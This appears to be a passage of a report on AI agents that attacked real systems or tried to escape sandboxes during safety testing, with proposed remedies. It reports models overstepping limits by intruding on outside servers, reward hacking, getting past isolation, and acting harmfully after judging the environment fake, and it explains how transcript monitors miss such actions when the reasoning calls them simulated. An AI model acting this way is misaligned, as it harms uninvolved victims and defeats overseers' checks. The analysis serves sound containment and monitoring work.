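Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the security challenge they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real systems. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 is higher in its own chart.

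These percentages don't predict how often a model would do this in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often customers give agents tasks that are impossible within the rules. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in the security challenge, they first wrote, correctly, that the environment was fake. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while acting on the real internet, so it is not very reassuring if a model behaves well only when it takes its environment to be real.

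Anthropic found no single cause, but it identified a training decision that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and could earn a reward on them only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found much more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

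Reward hacking may also contribute to this behavior. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, and no production Claude model attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic had also deliberately trained an experimental version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

### Recklessness compared with misuse

A malicious user chooses a victim and uses the data the agent collects. The agents in these incidents reached their victims mostly by accident, through a similar name or a nearby network address, and there is no sign that anyone later used the data for fraud or extortion. A reckless intrusion is therefore probably less harmful, on average, than a malicious one. The victim still has to find out what happened and repair the damage, and may not be able to tell from the server's logs whether the intrusion was reckless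 or malicious.

The two problems also need partly different safeguards. The question about school counsellors was harmless, so refusing it would have been absurd. Checking the user's identity would not have helped, because OpenAI itself was running the agents. A safeguard that examines each action can work against both problems, because an attack on a database looks much the same whatever the user wanted. When Anthropic applied its security classifiers to the actions in its three main incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each.

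It is less clear how much these incidents reveal about ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That view is weakened by the agents looking up statistics, whose tasks had nothing to do with security, and by Anthropic's own sandbox tests, which used ordinary coding work. However, the agents looking up statistics were apparently in training or evaluation, and none of the incidents clearly involved a customer's agent running with a product's full safeguards.

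In most of the cases, the agent could not finish its task by permitted means. The data was hard to retrieve, the target had gone offline, or the puzzle may have had no solution. This matters because customers also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

Researchers can't learn what a model is capable of if they never let it attempt anything dangerous, so the remedy has to be better containment rather than an end to testing. Anthropic's tests had no working barrier where one was needed, while the agents in OpenAI's tests got past the one they faced. Before a test starts, testers therefore need to confirm that it is actually disconnected and consider whether the model could break the isolation, which gets harder to judge with every generation of models. The AI Security Institute is adding controls on when its agents can reach the internet,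 according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Stating the scope clearly takes little effort and helps somewhat. In July, Anthropic thought that the models would probably not have reached the internet if the instructions had explained what was in scope. In its later replays, however, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would have been thousands of lines back. Mythos 5 also acted harmfully in 82% of runs of the simulated security challenge, even though the scope was stated. Testers should state the scope, repeat it and enforce it with technical limits.

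Giving the agent a permitted way to stop seems to work better than one might expect. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's incident with a command that let it end a broken test without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started soon after the target went offline, the model always used the command within four turns. In replays that started later, when the model had already begun to wonder whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command it used did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

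If a model can easily exit a task, it might abandon a hard one that it could have solved, and the test would then understate its abilities. Requiring the model to give a reason for exiting should reduce this. Testers could also include some solvable tasks that look broken and count how often the model quits them.

Live monitoring is necessary because the other measures can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic learned of its incidents from stored transcripts, weeks or months after they happened. It has since introduced monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

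Whether a monitor reads a model's reasoning greatly affects what it flags. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the incident with the internal research model if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. It would make sense to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

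A web research test is harder to contain, because an agent that looks up obscure statistics needs either the web or a very large stored copy of it. A tester who cannot disconnect the agent can still limit how many requests it sends to each site and block requests that contain attacks. More than 200,000 requests to one government website in a single day should have been easy for whoever was running the agent to notice.
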